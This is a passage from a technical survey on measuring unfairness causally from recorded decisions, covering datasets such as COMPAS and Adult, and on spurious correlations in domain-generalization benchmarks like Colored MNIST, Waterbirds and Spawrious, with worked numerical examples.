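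But the effect of one element is not the effect of the whole bundle. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorsed the approach when it was still new, but suspected that such studies manipulate the conditions under which people encounter or understand race instead of race itself. The effects of the elements add up to the effect of the bundle only if each element has the same effect whatever the others are. That condition fails in the version with a bonus for qualified members of group 1, where 0.03 is left over. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also still partly applies, because a qualification or a neighbourhood may mean something different to a decision maker depending on who has it. A researcher who studies only group 0 therefore learns the effect of the qualification for that group, which may differ from its effect for group 1.

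*Causal agnosticism about race* recommends the more modest position of withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause. An auditor who takes this position can keep most of the measurements. "Changing the name lowered the score by three points" describes an effect of a name, and remains true whether or not race is a cause. But the auditor can no longer report that number as the effect of race, or claim that a model which ignores the name is free of racial bias.

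## Causal estimates of unfairness from recorded decisions

Banks, courts and hospitals keep records of past decisions, but race, sex and qualifications were not randomly assigned to the people in those records. With strong enough assumptions about how the data arose, an analyst can still use frequencies in the records to calculate how much of a gap in decisions between groups is a direct effect of race or sex.

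### The Standard Fairness Model

Drawing a full causal graph for a real dataset is difficult, because someone has to decide for every pair of variables whether one affects the other. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a template, the Standard Fairness Model, which only requires sorting the variables into four groups:

- A, the protected attribute
- Z, confounders, which may correlate with the attribute but which it does not affect (age, for instance, if the attribute is race)
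- M, mediators, which the attribute may affect, such as education
- Y, the outcome or decision

Arrows may run from the attribute A to the mediators M and the outcome Y, from the confounders Z to M and Y, and from M to Y. A and Z may also share an unrecorded common cause, so race can correlate with age even though neither causes the other. The model rules out everything else, so the attribute cannot affect the confounders, and no unrecorded variable may influence both the attribute and the outcome, or both a mediator and the outcome. An arrow in the graph means only that an effect is possible, so the model's assumptions lie in the missing arrows.

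If the model holds, comparing people who share the same Z and M reveals the direct effect, and the observed gap splits into three sums:

- Direct = Σ [P(y | A=1, z, m) − P(y | A=0, z, m)] P(m | A=0, z) P(z | A=0)
- Indirect = Σ P(y | A=1, z, m) [P(m | A=1, z) − P(m | A=0, z)] P(z | A=0)
- Spurious = Σ P(y | A=1, z) [P(z | A=1) − P(z | A=0)]

Every term is a frequency in the record. For the employer whose formula is 0.2 + 0.1A + 0.4M + 0.2R, an outsider with the files but not the formula would find that group 1's selection rate is 0.10 higher at every combination of qualification (M) and region (R). The other two sums would recover the indirect effect of 0.12 and the spurious effect of 0.08.

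In the version where qualified members of group 1 get a bonus, these sums include the leftover 0.03 in the indirect part, but changing the mediator first would move it to the direct part. Plečko and Bareinboim average the results from the two orders, which gives 0.165 direct and 0.135 indirect.

They prove that the record determines the effects for the whole population, for one group, or for people with given values of Z. It does not in general determine the effects for one individual or for people who share given values of the mediators, and counterfactual fairness concerns effects of this kind. They also prove that the arrows within Z and within M make no difference to the effects that can be estimated. An analyst of criminal records therefore needs to know which set each variable belongs to, but not whether juvenile offences affect the degree of a later charge.

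One application uses 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. It treats age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and job details as mediators. The estimated direct effect of sex on pay is $9,980 ± $1,049. Under the procedure, an interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of disparate treatment. But the direct effect is the part of the gap that the recorded variables don't explain, so it also includes the influence of any unrecorded factor that affects pay and differs between men and women.

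### Deaths in intensive care

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, encountered this difficulty when studying hospital deaths. They compared Indigenous with other patients in about a million intensive care admissions in Australia, and African-American with white patients in about 39,000 admissions at a Boston hospital. The confounders were age, sex and, in Australia, the wealth of the patient's postcode. The mediators were chronic health, diagnosis and severity of illness. The table shows the majority's death rate minus the minority's, in percentage points.

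| | Australia | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Observed gap | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The observed gaps have opposite signs in the two places, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both. Minority patients were younger, which lowered their death rate, and sicker, which raised it. The direct effect is surprising because, among patients with the same age, diagnosis and recorded severity, those from the minority were more likely to survive.

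Plečko and colleagues think the survival advantage of minority patients more likely reflects different routes into intensive care than better treatment by hospitals. If minority patients have worse access to a family doctor, more of them end up in intensive care with conditions that could have been treated earlier, and these milder cases survive more often. Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, but 14 percent less likely to enter for planned surgery. Across twelve combinations of age and admission type, their survival advantage also tended to be larger where their excess risk of admission was larger (a correlation of 0.45). This is suggestive, but differences in how common the diseases are in each group could produce a similar pattern.

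The spurious part is also open to question because it assumes that group membership does not affect age at admission. Plečko and colleagues suggest that minority patients arrive younger because of chronic illness and poor access to care. If so, some of the 1.8 points is an effect of membership, and age should be treated as a mediator. The parts would still add up to the total if age were reclassified, so checking the sum cannot show whether a variable has been misclassified.

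### Adult, COMPAS and German credit

Much of the research on fairness has used three public datasets.

| Dataset | People | Recorded | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 48,842 respondents to a 1994 US census survey | Age, sex, race, education, marital status, occupation, hours worked | Income above $50,000 |
| COMPAS | About 7,200 people arrested in Broward County, Florida | Age, sex, race, earlier offences, degree of charge, risk score | New arrest within two years |
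| German credit | 1,000 borrowers | Loan amount and purpose, savings, employment, age, a joint code for sex and marital status | Good or bad credit |

The correct causal estimate isn't known for any of these datasets. Nobody knows what a woman in the Adult dataset would have earned had she been a man, so if two methods report direct effects of 5 and 12 points, we can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth. Predictive accuracy doesn't help, because a model can predict incomes well even when an analyst attributes the wrong share of the income gap to the direct effect.

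Plečko and Bareinboim report that non-white people in COMPAS, a dataset named after a commercial risk score used by courts, are 9 percentage points more likely than white people to be classed as high risk. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* estimates that the high-risk rate for white people is 2.6 points lower than it would be if everyone were white, and attributes about 85 percent of that difference to age. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) finds that race has almost no direct effect on predictions of reoffending. Much of the remaining disparity therefore runs through criminal records. But if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the neighbourhood affects both a person's record and the chance of another arrest. The data do not include neighbourhood, and the Standard Fairness Model assumes that no such unrecorded variable exists.

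Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue more broadly that risk assessment data contain measurement errors and biases, which researchers ignore when they use the data as generic benchmarks. Arrests, for example, are a poor measure of offending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica, which assembled the data, had mistakenly applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent.

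Adult is criticized for its age and for the $50,000 income threshold that defines its outcome. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of the population in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. They show that the size of the measured disparity changes considerably with the threshold. Versions of the data also differ. Wu and colleagues describe theirs as having 65,123 records and 11 attributes. They keep seven of the attributes and reduce each to two values.

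The German credit dataset has the worst defect for work on sex discrimination, because researchers cannot determine every borrower's sex from it. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, traced the loans to the 1970s and found that the published code table was wrong. In the corrected table, single men share a code with women who are or have been married.

Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from a larger and more recent census survey. They cover several prediction tasks, all US states and multiple years, and one task has more than 1.6 million records for 2018 alone. For criminal justice, *WCLD* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2023) contains about 1.5 million cases from Wisconsin courts. These datasets are larger and better documented and allow tests across places and years, but they still contain only one outcome per person.

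### When the record allows only a range

When the data don't determine an effect, Wu and colleagues find the range of values consistent with the data by replacing the unknown background noise with a list of response types. In the employer example, 80 percent of group 1 and 50 percent of group 0 have the qualification. Each applicant belongs to one of four response types, and if nothing confounds group membership and the qualification, the data limit the share of applicants in each type.

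| When the applicant would have the qualification | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- |
| In either group | 30 to 50 percent |
| Only as a member of group 1 | 30 to 50 percent |
| Only as a member of group 0 | 0 to 20 percent |
| In neither group | 0 to 20 percent |

An applicant from group 0 without the qualification would have had a 60 to 100 percent chance of having it in group 1. Belonging to group 1 would therefore have raised this person's chance of selection by between 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.34 and 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.50. The employer fails counterfactual fairness for this person, although no amount of data would narrow the range.

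For a larger graph, Wu and colleagues search by computer for the smallest and largest effects among all shares of response types that reproduce the recorded data. Both the effect and the constraint that the shares match the data are linear in the shares, so linear programming gives the tightest possible range. The number of types limits this method. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes has 2³², or over four billion, which helps to explain why they cut the Adult dataset down to seven two-valued attributes.

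Wu and colleagues tested their method on data from a model they had built, so they knew the true effects. With independent noise, one path-specific effect was 0.1793, and their method bounded it between 0.1772 and 0.1836. An earlier method gave a range of −0.2605 to 0.2656, which leaves the sign of the effect unknown. Counterfactual fairness was harder to judge. Wu and colleagues call a system unfair to a group of people if the effect certainly exceeds 0.1 in size, and fair if it certainly does not. They tested four groups with different characteristics, and the ranges were enough to decide between fair and unfair for two of them. For another group, the true effect was 0.34, but the range started at 0.09, so the method did not detect the unfairness.

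With a hidden confounder, the results were much worse. The ranges again contained the true value for all four groups of people, but each was exactly 1 wide. For example, one ran from −0.4548 to 0.5452, where the true value was 0.1507. Letting the person's counterfactual chance of a favourable decision be anything from 0 to 1 would give the same width, so the graph and the data added nothing to the ranges beyond the observed decision rate.

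### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. It is a compromise between assuming there are no hidden confounders, which is often implausible, and allowing them without restriction, which makes the answer useless.

Suppose the employer has no preference for group 1 but values experience (E), which the files do not record. The selection probability is 0.15 + 0.4M + 0.2R + 0.25E. At every combination of region and qualification, 60 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0 have experience, which adds 0.15 to the selection rate in group 1 and 0.05 in group 0. The files would show the same rates as before, and the analyst would again report a direct effect of 0.10, but the true direct effect is zero.

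In simple cases like this, the error is the effect of the unrecorded variable times the difference in how common it is between groups, here 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The finding of direct discrimination therefore holds if this product is below 0.10. For the recorded qualification, the product is 0.12, so an unrecorded variable about as important as the qualification would be enough to account for the whole direct effect.

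Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a sensitivity analysis for counterfactual fairness. They start with a predictor that would be fair if the noise terms of different variables were independent, an assumption behind the law school predictor built from the residual of each score. They then let the noise terms correlate, up to a limit chosen by the analyst, and compute how unfair the predictor could become. The method requires models with additive noise, and the analyst still has to justify the limit.

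Simpler metrics are also vulnerable. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Fishman et al., 2024) examined ordinary group metrics for three kinds of classifier on 14 common fairness datasets. It varied how far the recorded label departs from the outcome of interest and how people are selected into the data, among other problems. Even small biases could make the assessments uninformative, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by comparing error rates instead of using causal measures.

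### When nobody knows the graph

An analyst who cannot draw the causal graph may try to learn it from the data. Causal discovery algorithms test which variables become independent when others are held fixed, and keep the graphs that fit the results, usually several. For example, if education affects income only through occupation, then education and income are independent among people with the same occupation, but the same would be true if income affected education only through occupation.

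Causal discovery can also miss the relationships that matter most for fairness. Cinquini, Makhlouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Bias Injection Technique to Assess the Resilience of Causal Discovery Methods*, generated data from known graphs and added controlled amounts of bias while keeping the causal relationships intact. Even moderate bias led algorithms to miss or misjudge causal links, especially those between sensitive attributes and decisions, which represent direct effects. An analyst who trusts a learned graph that lacks such a link will report no direct discrimination, even if it occurred.

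Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, learn a set of candidate causal graphs instead of choosing one. They discard graphs that contradict expert knowledge, and for each remaining graph they sample values of the fairness measure that are compatible with the data. They then pool the samples and report an interval. On COMPAS, the spurious effect of being African-American raised the risk score, and the direct effect of being old instead of young lowered it. When there are many graphs, a 95 percent interval can miss serious unfairness if only the true graph implies it, because the interval excludes the most extreme samples.

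*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) trains models for interventional fairness, which requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same when the sensitive attributes are set to different values and the features that the decision maker may legitimately use are held fixed. For a physically demanding job, these features could be the applicant's physical test scores. The method learns a causal graph over clusters of variables, such as all medical test results together, which takes far fewer statistical tests than learning a graph over single variables. Since several cluster graphs may fit the data, the method lists sets of variables to adjust for, at least one of which is right for the true graph, and penalises the model for the largest unfairness estimated with any of these sets.

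In Chikahara's experiments, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than earlier methods. Like the Standard Fairness Model, the approach doesn't need the arrows inside each cluster, but it learns the arrows between clusters rather than requiring the analyst to supply them. The guarantee still assumes no hidden confounders, so the method can handle unknown arrows among the recorded variables but not missing variables.

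### Simulated data

Real records never include the true causal effect, so researchers generate artificial records for which it is known. They write down a structural causal model, draw a dataset from it, compute the true effect from the equations, and score a method on how close its estimate comes when it uses only the data. The employer's formula could serve as a small benchmark. With the original formula, the three sums would approach 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 as the number of applicants grew. With the experience version, and with experience deleted from the file, the sum for the direct effect would still approach 0.10. The true direct effect is zero in that version, so the benchmark would record an error of 0.10.

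The designer of a single simulation can easily choose equations that suit a favoured method, even unintentionally. *CausalProfiler* (2026) reduces this risk by randomly drawing causal models from a class that the user specifies. It also draws observational, interventional and counterfactual questions about them and computes the answers. The generator has guarantees about which part of the class it can sample. The tests include questions that the data cannot answer even in principle. On these, a method that returns a single number can score well by guessing the answer the generator produces most often, so a range that contains the true answer would be a better result than a single number that happens to be right.

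Simulation can also test advice about fairness, such as leaving sensitive attributes in the training data, selecting the other attributes in a certain way, or applying a particular correction for bias. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE, starts with a real dataset on which such a practice works. Its tool then searches for neighbouring datasets on which the practice fails, by altering some of the causal hypotheses behind the original and generating new data. The alterations represent problems such as wrong labels, missing data and shifts in the population. Some practices held up under these changes. A failure is a concrete warning if the altered dataset is realistic, but a practice that survives may still fail on a dataset the search did not reach.

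Good results on simulated data show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions may not hold for a particular court or hospital. The three sums would perform well on a simulation built on the Standard Fairness Model, since it would contain no hidden confounders and no selection. If its designers used it to model intensive care, it would generate patients who are already in the ward. The methods could then recover every direct effect accurately without anyone discovering that, in the real data, the apparent advantage of minority patients may have arisen before they reached the hospital.

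## Test sets that change which features predict the label

A model usually has to work outside the place and time its training data came from. Its accuracy often falls there, and one common reason is that it relies on a spurious feature. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the training images with the condition showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed. A shifted test set, in which the tube no longer accompanies the condition, would expose this.

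### Why causes should still predict elsewhere

Causal theory suggests predicting the label only from its causes. Suppose exposure to a toxin (X) affects the severity of an illness (Y), and severity affects the reading on a hospital's machine (S):

- Y = X + N
- S = Y + E

N covers everything else that affects severity, E is the machine's error, and X, N and E are independent with mean zero and variance 1. A predictor that uses only exposure has a mean squared error of 1, because it misses N. The best predictor from both variables averages them and has an error of 0.5.

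Now a new hospital buys a machine that reads c units too high. This mild intervention changes only the equation for S. The exposure predictor still has an error of 1, but the error of the other predictor rises to 0.5 + c²/4, so the two are equally good when c is about 1.4. The reading is still worth using at c = 1, where the error is 0.75, but not at c = 3, where it is 2.75.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the general result. Let Q range over all the distributions that interventions on the features could produce, and let ℓ be the loss. Then

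E_test[ℓ(Y, f_causal(X))] ≤ min_f max_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

No predictor has a smaller worst-case error across new environments than the causal predictor. This requires the features to include all the direct causes of the label. It also requires the new environments to differ only through interventions on the features, so that the label still depends on its causes in the same way.

Both conditions can easily fail. The first fails at a hospital with older patients if age affects severity and nobody records it. For the second, Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may improve teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the worst case, so another predictor can do better under a small shift, such as c = 1.

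### Invariant risk minimization

An analyst can pick out the columns that are causes in a table of patients, but a photograph has no columns for features such as the shape of a bird. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019, a training method that tries to find features that behave like causes without anyone naming them. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals.

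Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, pools all the data and minimises the average loss. IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), such that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e.

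This is hard to solve exactly, so in practice researchers add a penalty to the loss that grows as w gets further from the best classifier in each environment.

Suppose colour agrees with the label for 90 percent of images in one environment and 80 percent in another, while shape agrees for 75 percent in both. A classifier that uses colour should be 90 percent confident in the first environment and 80 percent confident in the second, so no single colour classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses shape should be 75 percent confident in both. IRM should therefore keep shape and discard colour, even though colour is more accurate. If colour agreed with the label equally often in both environments, IRM would have no reason to discard it. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) note in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that the training environments have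 to be diverse enough. A feature that happens to be stable across them may still not be a cause.

### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimization (IRM). The task is to classify handwritten digits by whether they are below five. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits a model that uses only shape to 75 percent accuracy. They then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 90 percent of the time in one training environment, 80 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test set. A model that uses only colour therefore averages 85 percent accuracy in training and scores 10 percent on the test set.

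*Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that several standard methods were accurate in two test environments but did badly in the third, where the colours were reversed. Adding another training environment where colour mostly agreed with the label did not solve the problem, but adding one where colour mostly disagreed brought accuracy in the worst environment much closer to the rest. Special methods therefore matter most when colour mostly agrees with the label in every training environment.

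Researchers can also give a method information about the test environment by accident, if they use that environment to tune the method's settings. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the gains from specialised methods on Colored MNIST disappear without this tuning. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a different version of the dataset. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72 percent accuracy on shifted data and ordinary training reached 69 percent. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91 and 90 percent. Training on grey digits, which removes the shortcut, gave 93 percent.

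Researchers disagree to some extent about the causal graph. In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) reject the usual account, in which a hidden common cause links colour and label. They argue that ordinary training would cope with the colours if that account were right, but it does not. They also argue that the link arises because the model's learned representation depends on both colour and label. The disagreement makes little difference to the benchmark, because its designers decide how often colour and label agree, but it matters for methods that adjust for colour, since adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce bias.

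Waterbirds consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water, with 95 percent of the training birds on the matching background. The usual score is accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classifies least accurately. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss, reaches 90.5 percent. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) take this score as a sign that the benchmark has become too easy, and add that balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty.

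However, such methods typically require someone to know the spurious feature in advance, as *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) points out. Waterbirds is also still hard when methods receive a very small amount of unlabelled data from the target environment. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), some methods did worse than ordinary training in this setting. The paper's method improved on ordinary training by 38.9 percent on Waterbirds but only 6.6 percent on Colored MNIST.

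Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that a model trained in the ordinary way can rely on a spurious feature, such as the background, even when a stable feature, such as shape, predicts the label perfectly. This can happen even if the stable feature is simple to use and the spurious one is sometimes wrong.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, describe a case where the better feature is harder to learn. Their data are points arranged like the blades of a windmill. A variable A determines a point's blade, and a variable B determines its distance from the centre. A causes B, and the two normally have the same value, but the researchers set B at random in 400 of the 40,000 training points. A network trained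 on these data predicted A with 99.97 percent accuracy on ordinary points but 58.56 percent when B was random, although a point's position always determines A exactly. Showing the network the 400 points as often as all the others combined raised its accuracy to 68.65 percent when B was random but lowered it to 93.24 percent on ordinary points.

### Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues wanted realistic images with harder correlations, so they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They discarded pictures whose automatic captions did not mention the dog. The resulting dataset has 152,064 images in six versions. Image generators introduce their own problems, which matter more when testing for bias.

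In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background. In the hardest version, 97 percent of bulldogs in one training environment and 87 percent in the other are in the jungle, with the rest on a beach. Dachshunds are mostly on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in the desert. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on mountains, the dachshunds in snow, the labradors in the desert and the corgis in the jungle. A model that classified images only by background would get every test image wrong.

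In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share two backgrounds during training, and the other two breeds share two others, so the background identifies the pair of breeds but not the individual breed. In the test, the pairs exchange backgrounds, which Lynch and colleagues compare to two groups of animals swapping territories for the winter.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for the larger of their two main networks.

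| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 77.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| IRM | 75.5 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| GroupDRO | 80.6 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
| CausIRL | 89.3 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 68.9 | 77.2 |
| CORAL | 89.7 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 68.0 | 77.5 |

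All the methods scored 98 to 99 percent on images with the training backgrounds. The errors are consistent with the models using the background. In the hard one-to-one version, models trained the ordinary way most often misclassified dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds stand in snow, as did most of the labradors in the training images. Every breed has the same number of images, so balancing the classes can't help.

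The results give less support to causal methods. IRM barely beat ordinary training, and with the smaller network it came last, at 60.6 percent against 63.1. CausIRL, also causally motivated, did well, but no better than CORAL, which just matches the means and covariances of the features across environments. The difficulty levels are also approximate. Lynch and colleagues set them by how well an ordinarily trained classifier did, but with the larger network that classifier did worse on the medium many-to-many version (53.1 percent) than on the hard one.

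### When the shift is too small

Colored MNIST and Spawrious make drastic changes. A smaller change may not penalise models for using the shortcut. Suppose background agrees with the label for 95 percent of training images and shape for 85 percent. A model that classifies a share w of images by background and the rest by shape has an accuracy of 85 + 10w percent on data like the training set. If background agrees with the label for q percent of the test images, and shape still for 85 percent, the model's test accuracy is 85 + (q − 85)w percent, so using background more lowers test accuracy only if q is below 85.

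| Share of images judged by background | Accuracy on data like the training set | Test with background agreement of 90% | Test with background agreement of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Half | 90 | 87.5 | 47.5 |
| All | 95 | 90 | 10 |

The pure shortcut scores highest on the weakened test. Each point of accuracy gained on the original data adds half a point on the weakened test but loses seven and a half points on the reversed test. Performance in this example does not collapse at 90 percent, although *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes collapse as the inevitable result of shortcuts when the training and test distributions differ.

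Across many models, better accuracy on data like the training set goes with better accuracy on shifted data, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". They have often taken it to mean that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) say they think the test sets are at fault. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

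An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states more simply that the spurious correlation has to reverse or become noisy enough. In the example, any background agreement below 85 percent would meet this condition, including 50 percent, where the background carries no information.

Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading datasets. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations, and only a few were well specified. Stanford HAI reports that the datasets came from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and that the researchers recommend against averaging results over datasets, because the average can hide the few that matter. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic.

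Averaging within a dataset can hide failures too. Suppose the background matches the label in 95 percent of cases, as in the original data, for nine tenths of the test images, but the correlation is reversed in the other tenth, where they match in only 10 percent of cases. They then match in 86.5 percent of cases overall, so relying on the background still improves accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in widely used benchmarks. They found some, occasionally more than half of the test set, in which models with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy on the shifted data. A search like this can find subsets by chance, so it matters that the images in them also share recognisable content.

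Whether accuracy on the original and shifted data rises together, known as accuracy on the line, also depends on how the models are trained. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST whose test set weakened the correlation between colour and label. With few wrong labels in the training data, the two accuracies rose together. With many, one rose as the other fell, unless training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. Two research groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same test set if their training data had different amounts of label noise or they stopped training at different points.

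Whether a test is misspecified also depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to know how a model will do at a neighbouring hospital needs a test with the shift that actually occurs, even if the shift is mild. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) counts a benchmark as good only if ordinary training fails on it. This criterion is reasonable for comparing remedies, but benchmarks chosen this way cannot show how often ordinary training fails in practice, since they exclude the cases where it succeeds.

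### Ordinary training against specialised methods

The debate started with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed to test domain generalization, the task of predicting well in environments absent from training. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under the same conditions and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, did as well as the best specialised methods.

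The datasets explain part of this. In PACS, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. *OoD-Bench* (2022) calls this diversity shift, because the new environment brings unfamiliar styles, and distinguishes it from correlation shift, where a feature's relationship with the label changes. Theory about spurious features concerns correlation shift, so a tie on PACS is only weak evidence against it. Lynch and colleagues followed DomainBed's tuning procedure on Spawrious and found a gap of 7.3 points between the best method and ordinary training.

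Zhang and colleagues found that results on medical data also depended on the type of shift. They compared eight methods on intensive care records and chest X-rays, and on the original X-rays none was consistently better than ordinary training. They then added a false clue to the intensive care data, a copy of the label that was wrong for some patients. In one training condition it was wrong for about 10 percent of patients on average, but in the test it was wrong for 90 percent. In experiments of this kind, specialised methods improved results only slightly, and only when the spurious correlation was strong.

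### Causal features in real tables

Nastl and Hardt tested the theory more directly by deciding themselves which features were causal. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, all with natural environments, and sorted the features using existing research and a doctor's advice. In the diabetes prediction task, the environments are racial groups. They classed education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causal, and obesity and diet as arguably causal, because diabetes can also affect them. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

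They trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features and compared accuracy in the training environments with accuracy in a new one.

| Finding, allowing for error bars | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Using all features gave the best accuracy in both old and new environments | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common label | 7 of 16 |
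| Adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |
| IRM or another causal training method beat standard models trained on arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

Accuracy dropped less with causal features in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the model just predicted the majority label. Causal discovery algorithms didn't help either. PC, the best known of them, found any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. It classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result of it.

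Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few misclassified features could explain the result. They drew 500 random sets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions all came from a task that predicts whether pupils answer a question correctly. There, leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new schools, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

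They offer a partial explanation. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, and not in what the combination predicts, the best predictor in one environment is the best in all of them, so an analyst should use every available feature. This would not apply to the background and shape example, where the same background predicts a different label in the reversed test.

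### Wrong causes or mild shifts?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the chosen features do not behave like a complete set of causes, which should have the same relationship with the label in every environment. In the three tasks where causal features did worst, many of them were among the features whose relationship with the label changed most between environments. In the income task these included place of birth and race. Many of the non-causal features barely changed in their relationship with the label, so it is unsurprising that using them helped. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that there were hidden confounders.

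The second possibility is hard to deny. In the two tasks based on intensive care records, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal, so the condition that all direct causes be present was very unlikely to hold. Nastl and Hardt accept this and say they are questioning whether the assumptions are realistic, not whether the theorem is correct.

Machlanski and colleagues' first criticism, that the study did not check whether features were stable before including them, is harder to use as a defence of causal prediction. If only stable features may count as causes, causal predictors will generalise well by definition, and the advice to an analyst becomes "use stable features". This advice is sensible, but following it requires data from several environments rather than knowledge of causes.

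Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the label is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r represents the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test. If there is a single r that is independent of x, b = 1 and the variances are 1, a predictor that uses only x has an expected squared error of 2 in both tests. A predictor that uses both x and r has an error of 1 if s stays the same and 5 if it flips. The simulation confirms that reversals favour the predictor that uses only x. However, r is on the right-hand side of the equation for y, so if the equation is read as structural, r is also a cause. The result is about avoiding features whose relationship with the label reverses, whether or not they are causes.

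The other reply is that natural shifts may be too mild for causal predictors to have an advantage, as with the machine that reads only one unit too high. Nastl and Hardt agree, and in their simulations causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong. They conclude that it is up to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods succeed.

One suggested task is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. In a well-known set of hospital records, asthma patients died of pneumonia less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. This treatment is the missing direct cause. Asthma plausibly makes pneumonia more dangerous, so dropping it as a spurious feature would be a mistake, and someone deciding whether to send patients home needs the opposite prediction.

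### Larger datasets and pretrained models

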